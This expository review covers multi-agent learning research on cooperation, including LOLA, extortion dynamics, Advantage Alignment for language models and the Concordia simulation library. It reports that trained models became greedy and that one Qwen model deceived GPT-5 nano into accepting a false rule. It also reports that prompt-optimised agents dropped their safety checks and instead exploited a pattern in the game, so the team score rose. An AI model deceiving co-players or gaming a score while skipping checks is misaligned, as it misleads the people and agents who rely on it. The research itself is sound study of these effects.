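In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player earns 1 more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, and 2 less in each round of mutual defection than in mutual cooperation. With α = 1.5 and a threshold of zero, one round of punishment is enough. A co-player that always defects then alternates between 4 and 1 and averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The agent averages only 0.5 against it, because it cooperates again after each punishment. With α = 5, punishment lasts three rounds, which lowers the defector's average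 to 1.75 and raises the agent's to 0.75. But a false alarm also interrupts cooperation for three rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a 5 by 5 grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the co-player's colour, the co-player loses 2. The researchers compared four strategies on the reward each earned against a copy of itself, how much less it earned against a defector than another defector would have, and how much a co-player gained by cooperating with it instead of defecting.

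| Strategy | Reward against itself | Difference from a defector's reward, against a defector | Co-player's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger defects forever once the co-player takes any action that grim trigger's own cooperative policy would not have taken. Two agents can cooperate equally well while taking different paths to their coins, so grim trigger mistakes these differences for defection and ends up behaving like a defector. The tit-for-tat agent ignores them because they don't change anyone's reward. The tit-for-tat agent gave similar results in a version of the video game Pong where agents learned from the screen image, and where the player who scores gains 1 and the co-player loses 2.

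In another experiment, the researchers fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner exploited a fixed cooperator and learned to grab every coin against a fixed defector. Against the tit-for-tat agent, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. So a strategy designed for a single game with a stranger also influenced what the other player learned over many games.

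To use this method, an agent needs a simulator of the game and must know the co-player's rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that all the best cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total reward in the same way. This assumption can fail in Clean Up, where two agents can both want to cooperate and still disagree about who should clean. In such a game, tit-for-tat can enforce a division of labour but doesn't determine which one the agents should adopt.

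*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the co-player's rewards. The agent learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each of its possible actions. It then estimates what it would earn itself in the co-player's position, and uses this estimate in place of the co-player's reward. Adding the estimate to its own expected reward produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces an adversarial one. The agent switches between the two as evidence of defection accumulates. Morri and colleagues report that a single such agent can induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise defect, even while it is still learning itself.

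Their agent models the co-player's behaviour and reciprocates, but doesn't model how the co-player learns. They limit the method to two players so that a punishment affects only the player that defected. With more players, reputation is an alternative. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Song, Huang and colleagues study groups of ten with randomly changing partners. Each agent learns from the game's rewards both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings.

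### Anticipating a learning step

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Unlike independent learners, a LOLA agent takes its co-player's next learning step into account.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected total rewards. An ordinary, or naive, learner changes θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹(θ¹, θ²) fastest. A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of this kind, with learning rate η:

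$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes of a value with respect to each parameter. Agent 1 then tries to maximise its reward after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For a small step this is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The second part is the amount agent 2's step changes agent 1's reward. Since Δθ² itself depends on θ¹, agent 1 can ask how to alter its own policy so that the step turns out better. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the direction in which a LOLA agent learns:

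$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$$

The first term is naive learning. In the second, the matrix in brackets describes how agent 1's policy changes what agent 2 has an incentive to learn, and the last factor describes how much agent 1 benefits if agent 2 learns it. (Strictly, differentiation produces a third term, because ∇V¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues dropped it, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored it.)

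A small invented example shows why this rule favours tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the co-player 3, so a player's average payoff is 1, minus its own rate of cooperation, plus three times the co-player's rate. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability b after a defection by its co-player and b + ρ after a cooperation. Here b is unconditional generosity and ρ is responsiveness. If agent 2 cooperates in a share q of rounds, the payoffs are

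$$V^1 = 1 - (b+\rho q) + 3q, \qquad V^2 = 1 - q + 3(b+\rho q)$$

Agent 2 gains 3ρ − 1 per unit of extra cooperation, so it learns to cooperate only if ρ is above one third. A naive agent 1 never reaches that threshold, because raising ρ lowers its payoff by q per unit and raising b lowers it by 1. For a LOLA agent, the shaping term adds 3η(3 − ρ) to the slope for ρ and nothing to the slope for b. With η = 0.2, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0, the slope for ρ changes from −0.5 to 1.3. The agent therefore lowers b and raises ρ, becoming less generous and more responsive. Tit-for-tat is the extreme case, with b = 0 and ρ = 1.

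Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the derivation assumes that agent 1 knows agent 2's payoffs and learning rate, and that it knows agent 2's parameters or can infer them from its behaviour. It also assumes that agent 2 is naive, meaning that it doesn't try to shape agent 1's learning. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly expects the other to yield to its shaping without shaping in return. *COLA* (2022) addresses this inconsistency.

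Later methods reduced the information an agent needs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to act as the learning rule. Once trained, it uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and it ranked first in their tournament of shaping methods across five games. However, whenever the rule played against itself during training, which was 40 per cent of the time in the first stage, both agents received credit for their average reward. Its cooperation with copies of itself therefore arose partly from shared rewards, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn about selfish agents.

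### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA's success was puzzling because the agents cooperated even though each modelled the other incorrectly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on extortion. Like greed and fear, the term refers only to payoffs. An extortionate policy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but gives most of the benefit to the agent using the policy.

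Researchers studied repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between naive learners, which update their policies frequently, and learning-aware agents, which maximise their reward over a long sequence of games while a co-player learns. Three findings explain how cooperation emerged.

First, learning-aware agents extort naive learners. Suppose agent 1 sets b = 0 and ρ = 0.4. Agent 2 gains 0.2 per unit of cooperation, so it gradually learns to always cooperate. Agent 1 reciprocates in only 40 per cent of rounds and earns 3.6, while agent 2 earns 1.2. That is slightly more than the 1 agent 2 would earn under mutual defection, but much less than the 3 each agent would earn under full cooperation.

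Extortion works badly when both sides use it. If each agent returns only 40 per cent of the cooperation it receives, cooperation falls to zero and both earn 1. But each agent's co-player has a ρ above one third, so an agent that cooperates by one more unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both agents therefore gain by becoming more generous until they cooperate fully. Meulemans and colleagues observed this shift towards cooperation when they took policies that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other.

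The third finding is that cooperation requires a mixed population of naive and learning-aware agents. Two unconditional defectors keep defecting because neither gets anything back for cooperating. Playing against naive learners gives an agent a reason to become responsive, and playing against other responsive agents gives it a reason to become generous. In the experiments, agents in mixed populations learned to cooperate even when they started as defectors, but populations of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

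This also explains LOLA's behavior. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner, but starts the simulation from the parameters of its actual co-player, another LOLA agent. If it looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles that responsive co-player, and both pressures are present. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents look many steps ahead, cooperation broke down. They confirmed that the resulting policies were extortionate by pairing one with a new naive learner, which submitted to it.

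These experiments used exact formulas for the expected rewards. For games without such formulas, Meulemans and colleagues developed a learning algorithm that doesn't need the co-player's parameters. A naive learner typically updates from a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game slightly changes its behaviour in every later game. The algorithm credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. Methods that gave these later rewards too little weight led to mutual defection in the same population.

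They also tested the algorithm in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up. Agents trained only with naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did beside agents trained with the rival methods, because the river was cleaner and the players attacked each other less. In a mixed population, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly among themselves and attacked less often. This is evidence from a game in which agents have to cooperate through movements, though it comes from five training runs with naive learners that did not start from scratch.

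### Diverse co-players instead of naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues had to decide which agents would learn quickly and which slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the earlier research, argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this division is unnecessary. An agent that can learn in context adapts within a game, so it can replace the naive learner. Its weights also change slowly over many games, so it can learn to exploit how other agents adapt.

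Their game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator −1. The learning agents were small recurrent networks that received the full history of the game. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents received no label showing which kind of co-player they faced.

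Cooperating in this game lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, so it benefits the agent if it raises the co-player's chance of cooperating next time by more than 50 percentage points. This is true for about one in eight random strategies, counting only the effect on the next round and holding the co-player's own last move fixed. The fixed co-players therefore gave agents a reason to find out how each one responds, rather than simply teaching them to cooperate.

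Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, advantage actor-critic, is standard for independent learners. In the second, which they call predictive policy improvement, the agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that lead to higher reward. Agents trained with either method came to cooperate with other learning agents, in results averaged over ten random seeds.

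Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told agents at the start who they were playing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy, so the agents didn't need to work this out during the game. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents played only against another learner. For the predictive method, this experiment also removed the fixed strategies from the initial training data, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The actor-critic agents, which had no such initial training, also defected.

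The researchers reproduced the mechanism in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise each one and find a good reply within the game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortionate agents against each other. Agents using the predictive method moved to cooperation. The actor-critic agents also moved towards it, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

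The fixed length of the games could also matter, because a known last round should undermine cooperation. Weis and colleagues expect their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. That may be true, but a larger network might learn to count rounds. Running the experiment with a random ending and with networks of several sizes would show whether cooperation depends on the agents' inability to count rounds.

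### What a game with two actions cannot show

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent sees whether its co-player cooperated, but in Clean Up, a co-player walking away from the river may be shirking or about to clean further along. The agent has to infer defection from many movements, often outside its view, and a mistake can start a cycle of punishment. It also has to learn how to clean. We therefore can't tell from the two-action result whether agents would discover reciprocity before they were competent enough to benefit from it.

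Diverse co-players are much easier to provide when there are only two actions, because five probabilities, which can be drawn at random, specify any strategy that depends only on the last round. In a pixel game, a network with random weights mostly wanders, so a population of such networks would behave nearly uniformly despite their different weights. Someone would have to supply co-players that clean, free-ride or retaliate, and the outcome might then depend on which ones they chose. The two-action game also has only two players, so it leaves out the difficulty of punishing one free-rider without hurting everyone else.

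### Training language models on payoffs

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to large language models, which already learn in context and have been trained on varied behaviour. The available evidence on training such models in dilemmas is less encouraging. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained openly available Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using rewards from three games.

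The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, to make it harder for models to rely on descriptions of the game in their training data. In the second, players divided items that they valued differently. In the third, Trust and Split, each player had a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins were worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players each sent one message, then made their claims at the same time. Over many rounds, both did best by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever valued them more.

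Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first and earned more than mutual defection would give, but its rewards drifted down towards that level during training. In Trust and Split, the models truthfully reported their hands and then each claimed all the coins. A small Qwen model trained against a frozen GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, learned to exploit it. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim.

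Piche and colleagues' alternative adapts a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment changes only the weight that each action receives in learning. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which its total reward exceeds what the agent would expect on average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment uses

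$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

Here A² is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the co-player, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the sum is 2, the total is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, and training reinforces cooperation. If the sum is −2, the total is −0.5 − 1.8 = −2.3, and training discourages it. Under this rule, an agent learns to help a co-player when it has done well so far and to withhold help when it has done badly.

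In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat. In the division game, they earned about 86 per cent of the reward available from full cooperation, but a single defection could end cooperation permanently. In Trust and Split, they cooperated with cooperators and with themselves, and almost always defected against greedy models. These results are averages over eight training runs. Piche and colleagues also trained a new greedy learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The learner came to cooperate because it found no way to earn more by defecting. A learner trained against Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent also came to cooperate.

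Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy under ordinary training, but this doesn't refute Weis and colleagues' findings. The models played half their games against earlier versions of themselves, which gave them some variety in opponents, but those versions were also drifting towards greed. A direct test would replace the earlier versions with fixed random strategies and lengthen the games from 10 rounds to 100, since models need time to benefit from adapting within a game. If the models still became greedy, the mechanism found in small networks would probably not carry over to language models.

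### Free-riding in a team that succeeds

Reward training can also raise a team's success without getting anyone to do the costly work. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studies pairs of agents that each have to choose an option. One of the options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Doing so costs a fee and means giving up a reward of 0.35 for solving a task of one's own. In the version where an agent receives a share s of the total team reward of 1, checking pays privately only if

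$$s > 0.35 + \text{fee}$$

With equal shares and a fee of 0.20, checking costs the agent 0.55 and yields it only 0.50, although the team gains 1. An agent that maximizes its own payoff will therefore skip the check.

Malenfant then automatically optimised the agents' prompts, judging each prompt by the game's overall score. For Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the game, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the optimised prompt relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, to zero.

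The agents had found a way to make the public good unnecessary in that game. This isn't quite free-riding, since no agent was relying on another's work, but neither behaviour would have been visible from a high team score. Malenfant's alternative compares outcomes with and without a check, using matched games that differ in which options are unsafe, and rewards the check for the difference it makes. Agents optimised this way kept checking when the regularity changed, though the openly available models often failed to use the information they received. He also trained models' weights, but mainly on demonstrations and correct actions, so those experiments don't show whether training on private payoffs produces free-riding.

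### Whether cooperation under mutual pressure is robust or fair

The agents in these studies cooperate because defecting would lower their later rewards. Selfish agents also cooperate for this reason in tit-for-tat and in every cooperative equilibrium of the folk theorem. A critic who calls this a truce between extortionists therefore shows only that the agents are still selfish. It matters more whether the cooperation lasts and how the agents divide the gains.

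In a symmetric game, equally capable agents put equal pressure on each other, so we would expect them to divide the benefit evenly. But nothing in the mechanism protects a weaker agent. Suppose one of the two extortionate agents in the invented example stops learning while the other continues. The agent that continues still gains 0.2 for each unit of cooperation, so it ends up always cooperating and earns 1.2, while the one that stopped earns 3.6. An agent that commits first or adapts more slowly can therefore take most of the benefit. Giving the two agents different learning rates or network sizes would show how large this effect is in practice.

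Robustness is doubtful for a related reason. Weis and colleagues' mechanism works because agents that adapt within a game are vulnerable to extortion. During training, both sides can respond to extortion by changing their weights. An agent released with frozen weights can't do this, but a newcomer can still train against it. Weis and colleagues showed that a frozen agent could be extorted this way, but that agent had trained only with fixed strategies. Repeating the test on the agents that learned to cooperate would show whether cooperation also made them harder to exploit, as Advantage Alignment apparently did for Piche and colleagues' models.

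The agents in the first control experiment defected when they were told who their co-players were, whereas people usually find it easier to cooperate when they know whom they are dealing with. Telling the agents removed their need to adapt to one another, and with it the pressure to cooperate. Because the experiment identified every co-player from the start of training, it does not show whether agents that have already learned to cooperate would stop if they later became able to recognise each other.

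## Why researchers moved from pixels to language

Agents in Commons Harvest could shoot their rivals but couldn't ask them to leave some apples for later. In his March 2025 talk at MIT, Leibo said that when language models became easy to work with, his team had to decide whether its subject was multi-agent reinforcement learning or cooperation, which it had until then studied together. The team chose to study cooperation among agents that can talk, although it was known for its earlier work.

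### The argument for the move

Besides this preference, Leibo cited the local detail in human morality as a reason for the move. His group's papers add further premises, including that the group had always studied cooperation and used reinforcement learning as a means of doing so. According to Leibo, game theory leaves space, time and language out of social dilemmas. He describes the video games as restoring space and time, and the newer simulations as restoring language.

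Another premise is that people cooperate largely by talking. People who share a fishery, for example, promise to stay out of the spawning grounds, give reasons for exceptions and complain about neighbours who cheat. According to *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), the rules of long-lasting fisheries mainly concern where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much. A community can state such a rule in one sentence, whereas the agents in Commons Harvest arrived at something similar only by shooting each other over thousands of episodes.

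Unlike a language-model agent, an agent that learns from pixels starts with random behaviour, so it has no language or customs. Leibo borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Walzer between thin morality, which nearly everyone shares, and thick morality, which is full of local detail, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. He considers it very important that an account of human behaviour can include thick morality, which is partly why his team turned to language. A researcher could write a reward function for funeral colours, but would then have to do the same for every other custom.

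A language model learns many customs from its training text. In the paper behind the talk, Leibo and his co-authors give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Safety researchers considered this a hard problem in 2016 because they expected to have to specify such common sense in a reward function. A language model already associates phones with owners, and a user can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

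The role of talk in coordination is easy to overstate. Hertz and colleagues point out that people in a shared space often coordinate by watching each other or using a landmark, without thinking much about anyone's intentions. Also, a language model that can describe a custom may not follow it when a program uses the model to act.

### A precedent in Diplomacy

Cicero, a program from Meta, had already combined language with planning in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. Then everyone moves at the same time, and players are free to break their promises.

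In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Cicero worked. A planning program predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose Cicero's move. It also chose a move for the player Cicero was addressing, picking the one that would help Cicero most among those the player was likely to accept. A language model then wrote a message to fit both moves, such as a request for support in exchange for a favour. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once.

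Bakhtin and colleagues also explain that they needed human data because training an agent by self-play, in which it learns by playing against itself, does not guarantee that it will play well with people in games that involve cooperation. In two-player games of pure conflict, certain self-play algorithms do reach a policy that no opponent can beat on average. An earlier self-play agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without talk, but did poorly among several human players because it had not learned what human allies expect. The researchers therefore trained Cicero's language model on messages from about 40,000 human games, and penalised the planner in training for departing too far from human behaviour.

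Cicero still used reinforcement learning to judge which positions were good, so adding human language to an agent doesn't require giving up reward. Leibo's group took a further step when it gave up reward.

### How Concordia works

The group's main tool is Concordia, a software library that Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. In ordinary agent-based modelling, researchers program many simple agents, let them interact and study the resulting patterns. Generative agent-based modelling uses a language model to produce the agents' behaviour, so researchers do not need to write rules of conduct by hand or build agents that maximise a payoff.

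Concordia also has a game master, named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons and Dragons, which handles everything the agents don't control. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The game master sends an agent an observation in English, and the agent stores it in its long-term memory.
2. The agent's components update. A component usually retrieves relevant memories and puts a question about them to the language model, such as "What kind of person is Alice?" A component can also be ordinary code, for instance a formula that computes hunger from what Alice has eaten and when.
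3. The program joins the components' outputs into one text, asks the language model what the agent does next, and treats the answer as an attempted action.
4. The game master decides what actually happens and records it in a sentence.
5. The game master updates quantities such as money or votes, and sends observations to the agents that would have noticed the event.

Let z_t stand for the outputs of an agent's components at time t, and let the function f join them into a prompt. If p gives the language model's probabilities for possible continuations, the agent's action a_t is a random draw:

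$$a_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f(z_t)\big)$$

The game master draws the event in the same way, from a prompt containing the state of the world and the attempted action. An agent's whole history would not fit into the model's input, so the components select the part that matters for the current decision.

Vezhnevets and colleagues call the quantities in the last step grounded variables. If an agent with five coins tries to pay ten, the game master can reject the payment. In a simulated fishing village, a researcher could write code for the growth of the fish stock and use the language model to simulate a quarrel at the harbour. The stock would then follow the same equation in every run, but a single word might change how the quarrel ends.

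*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version, in which researchers build the game master from interchangeable components too. An agent can also represent a company or a court. If an agent negotiates badly, a researcher can replace only its planning component and see whether the result improves.

### Alice and the apple

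Leibo explains a single decision using the example of an agent called Alice. Her prompt contains the sentences "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", followed by the observation that an apple and a banana are on the table in front of her. When prompted for what Alice should do next, the model will probably output that she eats the apple. This is only a prediction of what the character would do, but it becomes a decision because the program carries it out. In a full simulation, the game master would then check that nobody else had taken the apple, record that Alice ate it and inform anyone in the room.

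Suppose Alice's memory also contains a request from her friend Bob to save the apple for him. If a component retrieves this memory, the likely answer changes to the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also influence her in many other situations, whereas Bob's request concerns one apple. An agent that learns from pixels could also learn to leave Bob's apple alone, but it would need many rewards to learn what his request meant.

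The retrieval step creates a new way to misread behaviour. If no component retrieves Bob's request, Alice eats his apple, and an observer may mistake a failed search for selfishness. Researchers can check for this because Concordia keeps the prompts behind each action. In his talk, Leibo opened such a record from a murder mystery set on a train. He traced the murderer's decision to have a drink back to a justification for the killing, and from there to the murderer's election as class president at age twelve. The record shows what text the model received, but not which parts affected the answer. To find that out, a researcher would have to delete a memory and rerun the decision several times.

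### Choosing by consequence or by appropriateness

The questions in an agent's components determine how it makes decisions. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished a logic of consequence from a logic of appropriateness, and Leibo turns each into a list of questions.

| Logic of consequence | Logic of appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my alternatives? | What kind of situation is this? |
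| What are the consequences of each? | What kind of person am I? |
| How do I value those consequences? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |
| Which alternative has the highest expected value? | |

A villager beside a polluted river, as in Clean Up, could use either list. With the first, she might conclude that cleaning would take her an afternoon, that most of the benefit would go to others and that somebody else may do it, and go to pick apples. With the second, she might note that the river is dirty, that it is her turn and that a good neighbour takes her turn, and start cleaning. But the second list doesn't always favour cooperation. If nobody in the village has ever cleaned the river, she might conclude that a person like her leaves it dirty.

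Leibo values being able to run both kinds of agent, and hybrids of the two, in the same simulation. However, the same language model answers both lists of questions. Unless someone adds a component that simulates possible futures, the agent that weighs consequences is also only continuing a text. Comparing the two agents therefore measures how different questions affect one model's answers, rather than how a true maximiser differs from a follower of custom.

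Unlike a Markov game, the environment in Leibo's 2024 paper produces states and observations but no rewards. Vezhnevets and colleagues argued in 2023 that leaving out rewards helps when researchers don't know how people's choices combine into payoffs, since game theory requires them to specify the payoffs first.

The drawback is that some of this field's central concepts are no longer defined. Sequential social dilemmas and equilibria both require a measure of what each player gains. Without one, a researcher can't say whether a simulated village faces a dilemma or has reached an equilibrium. The researcher can choose a measure, such as the coins each villager ends up with, but must then assume that the villagers care about coins.

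Leibo calls his theory "reward free", but it still allows for incentives. For example, a prompt can say that Alice wants to get rich. He grants that his approach and reinforcement learning are in a deep sense equivalent, and that his will have succeeded only once it explains what reinforcement learning agents could explain. But he claims that it explains some things more simply, especially changes in preference. A simulated person who has built up happy memories of classical concerts may start to answer "What kind of person am I?" with "one who likes classical music". Reinforcement learning researchers usually fix such a preference in the reward function from the start, although they could build a more complicated model in which it changes.

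The agents receive no rewards in the simulation, but the company that built the language model may have trained it with rewards. This training can give the model tendencies not described in any prompt.

### Questions that faded, survived or appeared

When researchers switched to language models, they lost the most interest in whether selfish learners can discover cooperation from scratch. A language model has been trained on millions of texts that describe cooperation, so a cooperative first move is no evidence of how cooperation could begin. Switching to language models did not answer the question, and others still work on it, as Weis and colleagues did in 2026 with small networks.

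In a text simulation, the difficulty of carrying out a policy also matters less. Yasir and colleagues' agents had to learn to catch a stag, but a language-model agent can just state that it hunts one. The code or the game master's narration then determines whether the hunt succeeds. In this respect, the simulation can resemble a matrix game, where a player cooperates by choosing an option.

Free-riding remains a problem, since an agent can promise to clean the river and then pick apples. Equilibrium selection also remains a problem, but if one language model plays every villager, their common training may make the same option obvious to all of them, much as a brighter colour attracted the agents in the berry field. A group that quickly agrees on a rule may therefore have had little disagreement to resolve. Agents must still cope with unfamiliar partners, an ability that a contest built on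 Concordia was designed to test.

One largely new question is which norms a model brings to a situation before anyone has sanctioned anything. Another is whether what agents say commits them to act on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a promise changes nothing for a player who cares only about payoffs, because breaking it gains 1 whatever the other player does. An enforced penalty of more than 1 would make keeping the promise the better choice. In the Stag Hunt, a promise looks more useful because hunters want to match each other. But a hunter who intends to defect also wants the other to believe a promise to cooperate, since defecting earns 3 if the other cooperates and only 1 otherwise.

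*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, from 2022, avoids the problem by giving Diplomacy agents a protocol for binding contracts. Language-model agents might keep a promise even with no penalty for breaking it, because people in their training texts often do. Researchers could test this by replaying the same situation with and without the promise. They would also need a version in which a bystander mentions cooperation, in case the word alone makes the agents more likely to cooperate.

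It remains unclear whose culture the agents represent. In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that any model will simulate some people better than others, and that it may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience, especially for minorities. For example, simulated herders might manage their pasture the way outsiders have described, not the way real herders do.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also hoped to find out when a community that shares a resource develops rules that can govern it. They suggested simulating gold-rush California and medieval Iceland, which Hadfield and Weingast had used as examples of legal order without central enforcement. Language models can state such rules, which agents that learned from pixels could not have done, but their training data probably includes accounts of what happened in both places.

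### Whether the simulations can be trusted

Vezhnevets and colleagues recognised this contamination problem, saying that asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a valid experiment because its training data includes countless papers about the game. Many researchers respond by presenting the same incentives in a different story, but a model may still recognise the pattern. A more informative test would vary the story and the payoffs separately. One version would keep the two prisoners but make cooperation the better choice for each, and another would put a real dilemma into an unfamiliar setting. If the model's choices follow the story rather than the payoffs, it is probably reproducing patterns from its training data. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* compares the effects of structure and framing.

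Small changes in a prompt can also alter the results. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend sampling many phrasings and incidental details to check that differences which shouldn't matter don't affect the outcome. They add that even extensive sampling can't replace a test against new data, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

Incentives are also harder to control. In Gathering, the researchers knew that their agents learned only from apples. A prompt that sets the price of a fish at three coins determines what Alice receives but not how much she wants it. In interdependence theory's terms, the researcher controls the given matrix but not the effective one. Experimenters who pay human volunteers have the same difficulty, so this difficulty alone doesn't rule out the method. But those experimenters often want to learn about the volunteers' motives, whereas a model's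 apparent motives may be a by-product of how a company trained it.

A more basic loss is that researchers can no longer watch cooperation begin. Perolat and colleagues could follow their agents from random wandering through the collapse of the harvest to its recovery, but a pretrained model acquires its willingness to cooperate before the experiment starts. Leibo describes beginning with a model that knows something about a culture as "a different starting place", and it is arguably more realistic, since no child grows up without a culture. Researchers can still observe how a simulated village develops a rule for a resource it has never had before, but not how its members acquired the ability to make rules.

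Finally, a simulation that sounds human may not predict what humans do. Vezhnevets and colleagues made this problem central to their 2023 paper and said the field's highest priority was to find the conditions under which predictions can be trusted. They rank evidence from real life highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. Their ideal test compares a model's predictions with human behaviour that could not have influenced the model or its design. They also recommend asking whether one model predicts better than another, which is easier to establish than whether either can be trusted on its own.

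The older reinforcement-learning agents are not necessarily better validated. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that simulations with such agents have often relied on agreement with theory, the weakest kind of evidence on their list, and cite Perolat and colleagues' work as an example. How much validation a study needs also depends on its purpose. In 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguished between using Concordia to compare AI systems, to generate stories and to model real social processes. Agents need to resemble people if a researcher wants to predict how a fishing village will respond to a quota, but not if the researcher wants to know how AI agents treat one another.

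They also warn that a single scenario can't serve all three purposes equally well, because rules that make for a satisfying story can violate cause and effect. This matters for cooperation because a language model that narrates the world may be biased towards stories in which quarrels end in reconciliation. Two simulated neighbours might then share their water because the game master arranged events that way, not because either chose to. Rerunning the scenario with the same agents but a different model as game master would expose such a bias.

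### The case for keeping both methods

Leibo and his co-authors published their theory of appropriateness in December 2024. That same month, he and Köster also completed *Beyond the Matrix* with Hertz and Janssen. It defends multi-agent reinforcement learning as a way to study how people manage shared resources, so the group did not reject its earlier method when it changed direction.

Hertz and colleagues emphasise that pixel-learning agents need no prior understanding of a task. The same design can learn many different games from scratch, and how the agents treat one another results from the game, its rewards and the learning method. People can play the same games, so researchers can compare the agents' behaviour with people's and then adjust the agents' memory, attention or rewards. The games also include the small actions through which people cooperate. In Clean Up, two players can take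 turns at the river, or each can look after a stretch of it and eat the apples nearby. A matrix game would represent both arrangements simply as cooperation, although taking turns requires trust and dividing the river requires boundaries.

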